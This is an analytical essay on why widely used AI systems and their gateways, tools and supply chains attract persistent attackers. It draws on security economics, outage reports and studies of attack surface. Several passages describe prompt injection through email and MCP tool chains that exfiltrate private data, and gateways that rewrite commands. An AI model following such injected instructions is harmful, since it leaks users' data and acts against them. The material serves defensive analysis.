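# Why widely relied-upon AI systems attract persistent and skilled attackers

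## What makes an AI system widely relied upon, and what its attack surface is

An AI system is widely relied upon if many people or organisations use it and would lose something if it failed. Chatbots are the familiar example. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, as of February 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Other widely relied-upon systems are nearly invisible to those who depend on them, such as a model inside another company's product, or software that passes requests between businesses and model providers. A successful attack on any of these systems can reach all of its users at once, which is the usual explanation for why they attract skilled and persistent attackers. Whether this explanation holds depends on which parts of an AI system organisations share and what an outsider can do to those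 parts.

### The parts of a deployment

A company's staff might use an AI assistant to handle email, search documents and write code. The assistant is built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The company rarely owns the model. It sends text over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model on its own computers and sends back an answer. The provider keeps the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish their weights, so a company can run those models itself. Since many customers use the same model, a weakness in it is present in all their products.

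A gateway, which researchers also call a router, often sits between the company and the provider. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) gives OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Cloudflare AI Gateway and Portkey as examples. Developers use gateways to manage keys, cut costs, switch between models and fall back on a second model when the first fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

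According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the gateway checks who is making each request, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's secret key, forwards the request, passes the answer back and records the usage for billing. To do this, it has to end the encrypted connection from the company and open a new one to the provider. The gateway therefore holds prompts, answers and any passwords in the traffic as readable text, and the company's software cannot tell whether the answer it receives is the one the provider sent. The most widely deployed open-source gateway template has tens of thousands of installations.

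The assistant also needs material that was not in the model's training data, such as last week's contracts. Retrieval software searches an index of documents, or the web, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, alongside the user's request. Strangers wrote some of those passages, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user.

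Tools are functions that let an assistant do more than write, such as send a message or run a command. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools, runs the ones it calls and returns the results, in a loop. A system that works this way is an AI agent. Many tools connect through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers, the small programs that offer them. Many tools also need credentials, the keys and tokens that prove to a mail service or a bank that the assistant may act for someone. A coding assistant may use the developer's own credentials, because its tools run on the developer's machine and its commands have the developer's permissions.

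The attack surface also includes the software supply chain, meaning the libraries, plug-ins, connectors and model files that the company installs from other people, along with their updates. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, notes that data from daily use can also flow back into further training, so what a stranger types may later shape the model that others use.

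The survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Dehghantanha, 2026) sorts the parts of an agent by how much the rest of the system must trust them. An attacker who compromises the model weights, the standing instructions, the software that runs tools, the store of secrets or the company's document index undermines the whole system. The system should treat user input, outside content and tool output as untrusted from the start. Gateways aren't on the list of trusted parts, but they belong there by the same test, because whoever controls one can read the secrets and rewrite the answers.

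### Surface, vulnerability, route and motive

The attack surface of a deployment is all the points on its boundary at which an outsider can try to put data into it, take data out of it, or influence what it does. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a similar definition. A point belongs to the surface if an attempt is possible there, whether or not it would succeed.

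A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attempt succeed. It can lie in the software, but NIST's *vulnerability* entry also includes weak security procedures and internal controls. IEEE's *Vulnerability* page explains that a weakness leads to harm only if an attacker is able to exploit it and has a path to it. That path is the attack route, and the motive is whatever the attacker wants to achieve.

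A single email to the company's assistant can involve all four. The inbox is part of the attack surface because anyone can write to it. The vulnerability is the model's failure to tell a quoted instruction from a real one. The route runs from the inbox through the model to the tool that sends mail, and the motive may be to steal a customer list and sell it. Each of these can change independently. A better model removes much of the vulnerability, but anyone can still write to the inbox. A company that wins a famous client gives attackers a new motive, even if its software stays the same. Integration, which connects an AI system to other services, data and tools, mainly affects the attack surface and the routes, while popularity mainly affects the motive.

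Dehghantanha lists seven attacker goals, including data theft, fraud and running up the victim's bills, and notes that some are only steps towards others. For example, an attacker may first seek extra privileges or a lasting foothold, and steal the data later.

### Measuring a surface

The simplest measure is to count the points, and it misleads, because some points are far more useful to an attacker than others. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, a group that included the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, proposed to weigh each point instead. They sort what an attacker can use into methods (the pieces of a program that take in or send out data), channels (such as network connections) and stored data that outsiders can also reach (such as files). Each item x contributes a ratio:

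contribution(x) = damage potential of x ÷ effort needed to use x

The attack surface is three sums, one each for methods, channels and data. A method's damage potential depends on its privileges, because an attacker who takes it over gains them. The effort needed to attack it depends on the access rights the attacker must first obtain.

For example, suppose full administrator privileges score 5 and ordinary privileges score 1, and the effort to reach a method is 1 if anyone may call it and 10 if only an administrator may. A method with full administrator privileges that anyone may call contributes 5 (5 ÷ 1). If only an administrator may call it, it contributes 0.5 (5 ÷ 10), half as much as a method with ordinary privileges that anyone may call.

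The group measured two mail servers and two file-transfer servers in this way, and checked the method's steps against a survey of twenty system administrators and two years of Microsoft security bulletins. They intended the measure for comparing similar programs. A high score means that an attacker could exploit whatever flaws a program has with less effort and to greater effect, not that the program has many flaws. Their damage estimates cover technical effects, such as gained privileges, but not money lost. A mail server with ten users would get the same score as an identical one with ten million, so the measure alone can't explain why attackers prefer one to the other.

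Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply the weighting to AI agents. They score each tool available to an agent at a given step: 0 for a tool that only reads, 1 for a change the user can undo, and 4 for an action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders. An assistant that can read, draft, send and delete mail scores 0 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. If the user has asked only for a summary, the assistant needs only the read tool, and hiding the others brings the score to 0 while it reads mail from strangers. One irreversible action should score higher than two reversible ones, but the exact figure of 4 matters little.

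### Reach, dependence and authority

The surface measure leaves out who and what a compromise of the system would affect. Reach is the number of users, organisations or systems that one compromise can affect. Dependence is how much those users lose when the system fails or gives wrong output, given the alternatives they have. Authority is what the system may do for its users, such as reading mail, running code or moving money. A system can be high on one of these and low on the others, so a single idea of importance doesn't capture them.

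| System | Reach | Dependence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular chatbot with no tools | Millions of people | Low for most, who can switch to another chatbot | None beyond producing text |
| A little-known agent that pays one firm's invoices | One firm and its suppliers | Moderate, as staff can pay by hand | High: it moves money |
| A gateway that few people know and thousands of firms use | Thousands of firms and their customers | High where a firm has no other way to reach its models | Little of its own, but it holds keys and can alter commands |

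The gateway is the easiest of these to underrate because it only forwards text. Whoever controls it can change a command on its way to a coding assistant, and the developer's machine will run the changed version. In effect, the gateway has the authority of every agent behind it. A firm that installs a gateway so it can switch providers during an outage also becomes less dependent on each provider and more dependent on the gateway.

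Nor is the chatbot worthless to an attacker for want of tools, since its operator may hold millions of private conversations.

### What an attack can damage

Security engineers divide damage into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Kiribuchi and colleagues map eleven types of attack on AI systems onto these properties. Confidentiality fails when a system's output gives information to someone who should not have it, as when an assistant quotes one customer's file to another or sends a password to a stranger. Integrity fails when an attacker chooses the system's answer or action. This can be hard to notice because models also make mistakes without being attacked. Availability fails when output is missing, late or too expensive. Dehghantanha's survey includes an attack called "Denial of Cash", in which prompts drive an agent into loops or extremely long answers that run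 up a damaging bill.

A system's authority largely determines how much harm a loss of integrity can cause, and dependence on the system largely determines how much harm a loss of availability can cause. Reach multiplies both kinds of harm, as well as the harm from leaked data.

### How integration adds ways in

Each service a company connects to its assistant brings in outside text, offers an action that such text might trigger, or does both. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents an auditing tool for AI agents that treats untrusted inputs as sources and privileged tool calls as sinks. The tool is meant to identify which source influenced which sink.

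Suppose the assistant starts with three untrusted inputs (incoming email, web pages and shared documents) and four sensitive actions (sending mail, editing files, running commands and making payments). All the text passes through the same model, so any input might influence any action, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 paths. Over the next year the company adds three inputs (the assistant's stored notes, a second model's output and results from an outside tool) and four actions (changing databases, operating a browser, making network requests and sending calendar invitations). There are now 6 × 8 = 48 paths, four times as many, although the total number of inputs and actions has only doubled, from 7 to 14. One more input would add eight paths, and one more action would instead add six. Most of the company's additions appear in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), a study of how to trace data through agent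 software, which lists memory, model outputs and external tools among the untrusted sources, and databases, browsers and network traffic among the things those sources can affect.

The count is an imperfect measure of risk because it treats a path to the calendar the same as a path to the bank account and includes paths that may not be open. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of real tools, each leading from outside text, through private data, to a message or post that carried the data out, and tried each chain ten times. The most reliable chain leaked data in eight trials and the least reliable in none. The researchers attributed the latter result to how little that chain's tools (a web scraper, a work-planning board and a music catalogue) had to do with one another. The choice of model made a larger difference. When they ran one chain on several models and client programs, GPT-5 and Claude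 Sonnet 4.5 never leaked data, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked it under every combination of program and prompt. The models date from 2025 and the programs ran without asking a person for approval, so these rates are a poor guide to the risk for a company with newer models and a confirmation step.

In other respects, 48 is too low. The chains in that experiment had a middle step, reading private data, which multiplying inputs by actions leaves out. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 487 tools that take in outside text, 406 that read private data and 190 that can send data out, yet only two of the 1,360 servers had all three abilities. Checking one server at a time would therefore reveal almost no complete chains, although a user who connects several servers can easily create one. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that their scores have the same gap, since a tool that is harmless alone can be dangerous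 when used in sequence with others. *Ghost in the Agent* also describes text whose effect is delayed, because it shapes an intermediate decision or stays in memory until a later session. An attacker with a stolen key, a dishonest gateway or a poisoned library does not need any of the 48 paths.

The larger assistant's defender has four times as many routes to examine, and an attacker needs only one that works. This does not necessarily make the larger assistant four times as dangerous as the smaller one.

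### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting persistent and skilled attackers at widely relied-upon AI systems can now be set out as four premises.

1. Compromise of a shared system is worth more to an attacker than compromise of a similar system with few users.
2. Attackers respond to what a target is worth, net of what it costs to attack.
3. Integration adds ways into the system.
4. Defence does not grow enough to cancel the effect of the other three.

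Even if all four are true, they support only the conclusion that a shared system should attract more attempts, and more capable ones, than a similar system that few people use. How many of those attempts succeed is a separate question.

Some of the reasoning behind this argument comes from research on financial stability. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, treats the expected harm from an agent as the product of a harmful action's probability, its severity and its "blast radius", a term close in meaning to reach. In the paper's model, a foundation model shared by many agents is an attractive target, and the worst losses grow with the number of agents if the attacker's gain grows with that number and the cost of the attack does not. Either condition can fail. An outage may hurt millions of people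 without earning the attacker anything, and a provider with millions of customers may be far harder to break into than a small firm.

The premise about attackers' choices is a claim about behaviour, so it needs evidence, however plausible it sounds. An opportunistic attacker, who wants as many victims as possible, whoever they are, may attack whatever is poorly protected. A targeted attacker, who wants one particular victim or asset, may have no interest in the other thousand firms that a gateway serves. For that attacker, the gateway is worth attacking only if it is the easiest way to reach the one firm.

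Integration is the least controversial part of the argument, but it explains only opportunity. Attackers have no reason to target an assistant with 48 paths if it has nothing worth stealing. Most of the dispute is about defence. Large providers can pay for security teams that none of their customers could afford, and one repair to a shared model protects everyone who uses it. But Nagaraj and Lee argue that organisations whose systems can infect one another spend too little on prevention, because each pays the full cost of its own protection while much of the benefit goes to others. They argue that this shortfall grows with how far a compromise can spread. The numbers in their model are illustrative, and they say the central open problem is calibrating it against real deployments.

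## What an attacker gains from compromising a shared system

The first premise is that a shared system is worth more to an attacker than a similar system with few users. For attackers who want money, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula for what an attack is worth:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

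An exploit is a working method, usually a program, for taking advantage of a vulnerability. The attacker develops it only once, no matter how many victims there are.

### The value of reach

Suppose an attacker can make $10 from each user of an assistant with 10 million users, and the exploit costs $1 million. The attack is worth $10 × 10,000,000 − $1,000,000 = $99 million. If an exploit for a similar assistant with 10,000 users costs $50,000, that attack is worth only $10 × 10,000 − $50,000 = $50,000. The dollar amounts are invented, but Carlini and colleagues make the same comparison, arguing that an exploit for software with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one for software with 10 million, though not a thousand times cheaper.

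In this example, the large assistant has 1,000 times as many users as a small one but costs only 20 times as much to attack. An attacker could spend $1 million attacking twenty small assistants and make a total profit of $1 million, or spend it attacking the large one and make $99 million. Attacking a small assistant is also riskier. If each user turned out to be worth $5, the attacker would only break even on a small assistant but would still make a $49 million profit on the large one.

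The formula helps explain the popularity of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Carlini and colleagues point out that the expected profit per victim is high, that the method works on any machine that stores data, and that criminals already have tools for running the extortion.

Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, suggest that the value of a breach grows faster than the number of users, which they associate with network effects. Ten people can form 45 pairs and twenty people can form 190, so a messaging service that doubles in size has about four times as many relationships for an intruder to exploit. The argument suits email and messaging better than chatbots, whose users mostly don't deal with one another through the service. For a chatbot, the value of a breach probably grows closer to in proportion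 to the number of users.

The formula has no term for the chance that the attack fails, so a well-defended shared system may be worth less to an attacker than its number of users suggests.

### Kinds of gain

The number of victims in the formula corresponds to the system's reach. Profit per victim depends partly on dependence and authority.

Victims will pay more to restore a service they depend on. A clinic that can't process referrals without its AI assistant has a strong reason to pay, while a firm whose staff can switch to another assistant in a minute has little. An attacker can also do more with a system that has the authority to act on its own. If an attacker tricks a chatbot with no tools into recommending a payment to a false account, the fraud works only if a person believes the answer and makes the payment. An assistant that pays invoices itself can send the money before anyone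 reads its answer.

Some attackers want something other than money. Carlini and colleagues model only criminals seeking profit, but they mention attacks motivated by curiosity (such as the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet) and ideology (such as the 1996 defacement of the US Justice Department's website). Other attackers want to disrupt a service, steal trade secrets or learn about a rival state's infrastructure. Reach, dependence and authority contribute differently to each kind of gain.

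| Gain | Main driver | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted payments and other fraud | Authority | The system can move money or approve a transaction; reach multiplies the takings |
| Records and passwords to sell | Reach | Every user adds more, even on a chatbot with no tools |
| Ransom for restoring a service | Dependence | Victims pay to end a loss they have no other way to avoid |
| Blackmail | Authority | An assistant that can read mail and files exposes more secrets |
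| Use or resale of victims' paid access to AI | Reach | More accounts supply more access |
| Espionage | Authority | The spy needs access to what one person or organisation keeps private |
| Sabotage | Dependence and reach | The harm grows with the number of users and with what each one loses |
| Influence over answers | Reach | A slight bias affects many people, especially those with no other source to check |
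| A way into other systems | Authority | The assistant's credentials open further accounts |

A spy who is after only one person still benefits from an assistant having 10 million users, because the target is more likely to be among them.

Victims' losses can also differ greatly from the attacker's gains. Geer, Jardine and Leverett cite figures from 2019 that put the median cost of a breach at $77,200 when it affected one organisation and $999,500 when it spread to several, about thirteen times as much. They also describe how the 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers to find websites, disrupted some 69 internet companies that relied on it, including Netflix, Spotify and Twitter. An attacker who wants disruption benefits from harm on that scale, but a thief does not, because none of the business that Netflix loses goes to the thief.

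### What outages reveal about dependence

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of one another. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI attributed its first problem to a routing error, which it fixed after about 34 minutes, but a second period of errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure fault that affected Claude's website, its coding assistant and the interface other companies' software uses to access its models. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours.

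*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from users in the United States. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) relayed users' claims that Google's Gemini was failing too. Outages of single services are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down at once. When several chatbots fail together, many users can lose their best alternative to the one they normally use.

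SpaceXAI apologised to "compute partners" affected by the Memphis failure, but Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* also left open whether the outages were a coincidence or were caused by a shared dependency that outsiders couldn't see. If two providers do rely on the same computing centre, a customer who pays for both as a precaution is less protected than it appears.

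Other outages show how many functions can depend on one service. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026), a status notice from 9 November, listed 14 affected parts of the company's developer interface in a single incident, including chat, file storage, content moderation and login. A developer who used OpenAI for both the assistant and the filter checking its answers could have had trouble with both at once. On 25 November, IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) recorded errors for some users over 4 hours and 24 minutes.

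Complaint counts and outage durations don't measure what people lost. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study that asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. Participants put tasks off or dropped them, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long work would take. An English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. One student said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

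The losses were limited. Some participants asked other people for help and found them more useful than a model, and some understood their work better because they did it themselves. The researchers chose ten people who relied heavily on these tools, most of them students. Since the participants gave up every language model, their experience was closer to the outages of 3 September than to the failure of one provider. The study suggests that a few days without AI would delay such users and make their work worse, but would stop them completely only on certain tasks.

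The companies attributed the September outages to technical faults, not attacks. Turning such an outage into a ransom would be difficult, because the attacker would have to keep the service down for longer than the operator needed to repair it. A firm that loses $2,000 an hour and expects the service back in four hours has no reason to pay more than $8,000. It may well pay nothing, because a payment by anyone else would restore the service for everybody. The provider is a more promising target for extortion, since all its customers would be angry with it. For an attacker who wants only disruption, a four-hour outage may be enough.

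### The monoculture argument

An attacker can multiply the profit from one user by the number of users only if the same exploit works on all of them. Security researchers argued about this condition in connection with Microsoft Windows long before language models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared the world's computers to a monoculture, farmland planted with a single crop, where one disease can destroy everything. They reported that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

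The report's main examples were Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from one machine to another). According to the report, they spread fast because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers"; nearly every machine had the same vulnerabilities.

Spare capacity protects against random breakdowns but is little help against such an attack, because the same worm can disable a backup computer that runs the same software. The report recommended using several kinds of software, so that an attack on one would leave the others working. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had warned against Microsoft's dominance during antitrust proceedings, published the report. It stated that the researchers had reached their conclusions independently, and the reasoning about backups holds regardless of who published it.

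Uniform software can also lower the attacker's costs. Geer, Jardine and Leverett list cheaper malware for the same or a greater reward among the consequences of a homogeneous code base. The attacker gets more victims without writing a separate exploit for each group.

Identical machines do, however, allow consistent management of risk. In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Geer (2005) saw only two choices, which were to accept a monoculture for that consistency or to avoid it in order to survive an attack. Security specialists seemed to have chosen the second for themselves. Geer estimated that about 30% of the laptops at their conferences were Macs and another 35% ran Linux, so an attack had almost no chance of spreading through the whole room.

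The same reasoning applies to a company that runs a second copy of its assistant as a backup. If both copies use the same model, the backup helps when a server crashes, but text that reliably misleads one copy will also mislead the other.

### Common exposure

Nagaraj and Lee turn the point about backups into a mathematical result. They consider a group of AI agents built on one model and split the harm to each agent k into two parts:

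harm to agent k = aₖ × J + ξₖ

J is a shared shock, such as a bad update or a hidden instruction that works on every copy of the model. It equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. The number aₖ is agent k's exposure to the shock, and ξₖ is the harm from its own, unrelated mishaps. Nagaraj and Lee then calculate the expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases.

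Suppose a large and growing group of firms uses the same model, and each firm has one agent fully exposed to a shock. Unrelated mishaps cost each firm an average of $2,000 a year. Each year there is also a 1% chance that a flaw in the model costs every firm another $100,000. The average yearly loss per firm is $2,000 + 1% × $100,000 = $3,000.

Among the worst 5% of years, the flaw strikes in one of every five, so the average loss per firm in those years approaches $2,000 + $100,000 ÷ 5 = $22,000 as the number of firms grows. Unrelated mishaps average out because they hit different firms in different years. The shared flaw adds $20,000 whether there are a hundred firms or a hundred thousand. Without it, the average loss in the worst years would approach $2,000, the same as in any other year.

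If the firms instead split evenly among ten unrelated models, each with its own 1% chance of a flaw just as costly to its users, the average yearly loss is still $3,000, but the figure for the worst 5% of years falls from $22,000 to about $12,900. A flaw now occurs in nearly one year in ten instead of one in a hundred, but each flaw affects only a tenth of the firms.

This calculation treats the flaw as a matter of luck, but an attacker looks for it on purpose. The 1% may therefore rise as more firms adopt the model and the reward for finding a flaw grows.

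Compromises can also spread from one agent to another through shared tools or credentials. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an outbreak stays small if each compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average, but it can spread to a large part of the group if that average is above one. If each agent connects to six others on average and an exploit has a 25% chance of crossing each connection, the average is 1.5 and a large outbreak reaches about 58% of the agents. If the agents use different models and the chance falls to 15%, the average drops to 0.9 and large outbreaks disappear.

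Another option is to divide the original group into ten isolated segments, which limits an outbreak to about 6% of the agents if the attacker starts in only one segment.

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that agents which follow one another more closely in a crisis share a risk even if no two of them run the same model. Spreading users across models therefore protects them from a flaw in one model, but not from a bad decision by one agent that the others copy.

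### Deployments that differ

Firms with the same model may deploy it in very different ways. One lets its assistant read email and send replies, another gives it only public documents, and a third requires a person to approve every action. An instruction hidden in an email has no effect on an assistant that never reads email. Zhao and colleagues found that even chains of tools with all the abilities needed for a leak varied widely in how often they leaked data.

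The Windows monoculture also had differences of this kind. According to Geer, Jardine and Leverett, the WannaCry ransomware reached some 200,000 devices in more than a hundred countries over one weekend in 2017. It exploited Windows machines whose owners had not installed the available patch, so the number of Windows users was a poor guide to the number of possible victims.

Nagaraj and Lee's formula accounts for such differences through the exposure aₖ. If the firms in the example had an average exposure of 30%, the figure for the worst years would fall from $22,000 to $8,000, still far above their average yearly loss, which would be $2,300. Differences between deployments shrink the common risk in proportion, but they remove it only if hardly any deployments are exposed.

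The protection these differences give users also depends on which shared part the attacker compromises. Hidden text has to get past the settings of each deployment separately. An attacker who controls a gateway can read every customer's traffic regardless of the permissions set on each assistant, though those permissions still limit which actions the attacker can trigger.

### The cost of each victim

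An attacker who gains access to a system often makes no money until they do further work, such as finding something valuable, contacting the victim or collecting a payment. Carlini and colleagues count this work as reducing the profit from each victim. They argue that it has forced attackers to choose between spending heavily on one valuable target (depth) and doing the same simple thing to everyone (breadth). An attacker with a million victims encrypts all their files, even if some victims have secrets worth more, because studying each one would cost too much.

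Both objections fit into the formula if the share of users on whom the exploit works and the work per victim appear separately:

value = share × number of users × (takings per victim − work per victim) − cost of the exploit

With the invented figures from the first example, the results are as follows.

| Assumption | 10 million users, $1 million exploit | 10,000 users, $50,000 exploit |
|---|---|---|
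| The exploit works on everyone, with no further work | $99 million gain | $50,000 gain |
| It works on 30% of users | $29 million gain | $20,000 loss |
| It works on 30%, and each victim takes $6 of work | $11 million gain | $38,000 loss |

The objections cut the gain from attacking the large system by almost nine tenths, but they make attacking the small one unprofitable. So they weaken the premise without overturning it, at least while the work on each victim costs less than the $10 that victim brings in. If it costs $10 or more, the attacker can't recover the cost of the exploit from ordinary victims, however many there are.

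The attacker may still profit by picking out a few rich victims. Suppose one user in 10,000 would yield $5,000 for $1,000 of work. The large system has 1,000 such users, who would bring in $4 million after the cost of that work, or $3 million after the cost of the exploit as well. The small system has only one, who would bring in $4,000, while the exploit costs $50,000. But the attacker has to find these users cheaply among millions of others.

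Language models make the search cheaper. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% were correct. The scan cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, or roughly 40 to 67 cents per employee, compared with $1.50 in total for the conventional tool. A model also found possible blackmail material without human help, including an executive's affair with another employee.

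The researchers tested only the search and threatened nobody, so the test doesn't estimate what victims would pay or how much work it would take to collect the money. They expected the search to keep getting cheaper as model prices fell. Cheaper models could also make it cheaper to build exploits for little-used software, which would reduce the advantage of attacking a shared system.

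## Which attackers come, and why some of them persist

The second premise is that attackers weigh what a target is worth against the money and effort needed to attack it. Some of the evidence is that many internet users neglect basic precautions, yet only a small fraction of them seem to become victims each year. If attackers used every opening, far more of these users would be victims.

### Profit on average

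Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average, and that a trick that works on a few people may not earn enough to cover the cost of trying it on everyone else. They therefore think it is wrong to assume, as people who work in security often do, that such an attacker will find the weakest link in any defence.

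Their example is a bank account that a thief could open by knowing the name of the customer's dog. Suppose it takes $2 of work to learn one person's dog's name, and one name in 10,000 opens an account containing $1,000. Learning a million names would cost $2 million and open 100 accounts, yielding $100,000. The weakness is real, but a thief who exploited it this way would lose $1.9 million.

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition for attackers who want money as:

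average gain − cost > 0

The average includes the attempts that fail, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. Turning access into money is often the hardest step. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with thousands of stolen passwords still needs people to receive the money and send it on in a way banks can't reverse. Each helper is useful only once or twice. Herley also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners just $2.7 million.

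Attackers also concentrate on a few methods. Allodi's *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* examined 75.7 million attacks recorded between 2009 and 2012, which exploited 374 vulnerabilities. Fewer than 10% of those vulnerabilities accounted for more than 90% of the attacks.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Herley divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked, N. In a scalable attack, such as spam or a worm, doubling the number adds very little to the cost:

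C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

In a non-scalable attack, the cost is proportional to the number of targets. For example, an attacker who sends emails mentioning each recipient's current project has to research every recipient. Opportunistic attackers mostly use scalable attacks, and targeted attackers mostly use non-scalable ones.

Scalable attacks are cheap, but an attack that reaches millions of people is hard to hide, so it alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals who copy the method. Non-scalable attacks are easier to hide, but the attacker has to choose victims well. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. Herley calculates that the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. For comparison, he cites figures showing that a positive mammogram was only about 14.5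 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley concludes that a targeted attacker needs value to be "both visible and very concentrated". Wealth in the United States is very concentrated, since by his figures fewer than 2% of people have more than the average. An attacker who has to work on each victim individually will therefore ignore almost everybody. Visibility is the harder condition to meet. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, which covered Herley's presentation of the paper, reported that targeted attackers often know little about how much money they could make from a system before they break into it.

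### What a shared system changes

A shared AI system can meet both conditions, because its operator is usually easy to identify and it holds many customers' data, keys or permissions in one place.

Suppose a gateway serves 5,000 firms, and each firm's keys and data are worth $400 to a thief who can sell them in bulk. Breaking into one firm costs $2,000 in skilled work, so the thief would lose money by attacking firms individually. The gateway holds $2 million worth of these keys and data, so a thief who spent $500,000 on each attempt would break even if one in four succeeded. The firms had been safe because none of them was worth attacking alone, and they lost that protection when they joined the gateway.

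Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in CircleID's *The Importance of Understanding Attacker Target Selection* that for almost thirty years attackers have recognised the value of systems shared by many organisations before defenders have. In the early 1990s, intruders placed eavesdropping programs on the main network links of internet providers, where they could collect far more passwords than at an ordinary site. Attackers later targeted payment processors, which handle card transactions for many shops. His most recent examples are SolarWinds and Kaseya, whose software other organisations used to manage their computers. The SolarWinds attackers wanted intelligence and the Kaseya attackers wanted money, but both could reach thousands of organisations through one company. Bellovin picked these cases to illustrate his argument, so they show that some attackers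 look for shared systems but not how many do.

AI could weaken Herley's distinction by making the work on each victim cheaper, as it did in the search of Enron's emails. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, argues that once the cost of an attack falls a thousandfold, choosing targets matters less than making as many attempts as possible. So far, though, writing programs with AI has not changed the business of cybercrime much, according to research by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas described in net.wars' *The Sutton effect*. Even if attempts become cheaper, a gateway with $2 million worth of keys will be no less attractive.

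### Five levels of capability

Attackers vary enormously in how much they can spend on a shared system. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND on how to prevent the theft of trained models, defines five levels of attacker. Each level describes the resources behind a single operation.

| Level | Who typically operates at it | People and time | Budget |
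|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Well-known criminal groups and industrial spies | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
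| 5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Level 3 also includes insiders, who have less money and expertise than a criminal group but already have access. Nevo and colleagues put the two together because defending against either takes a similar investment.

According to lucavauda, the exploit buyer Crowdfense pays up to $7 million for a complete method of breaking into an iPhone. That is seven times the whole budget of a level 3 operation, but a level 4 operation could afford it.

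The levels have hardly changed since 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reuses RAND's definitions to study the theft of research know-how from AI companies. Twenty experts consulted for the paper judged that attackers at every level, even amateurs, could feasibly use some methods, including exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured systems, tricking employees, and tampering with software that the company installs. These methods work mainly because people on the defending side make mistakes, so an unskilled attacker may succeed even against a system valuable enough to attract skilled ones.

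The definitions also measure an operation by the human labour it would take. An amateur with capable AI tools may now be able to do work that would have needed a level 2 professional in 2024, without spending more money.

### Aims, patience and fear

Attackers with similar budgets can behave very differently, because they want different things and have different reasons to avoid discovery. The budgets below follow RAND's levels, and the rest is a rough generalisation.

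| Attacker | Aim | Budget for one operation | Patience | Fear of being identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money | Up to about $1 million | Weeks or months, while the target still looks profitable | Arrest, unless they live where the police leave them alone |
| States seeking secrets | Information, often over a long period | $10 million or more for the most capable | Years | Discovery ends the supply of information and can cause a diplomatic dispute |
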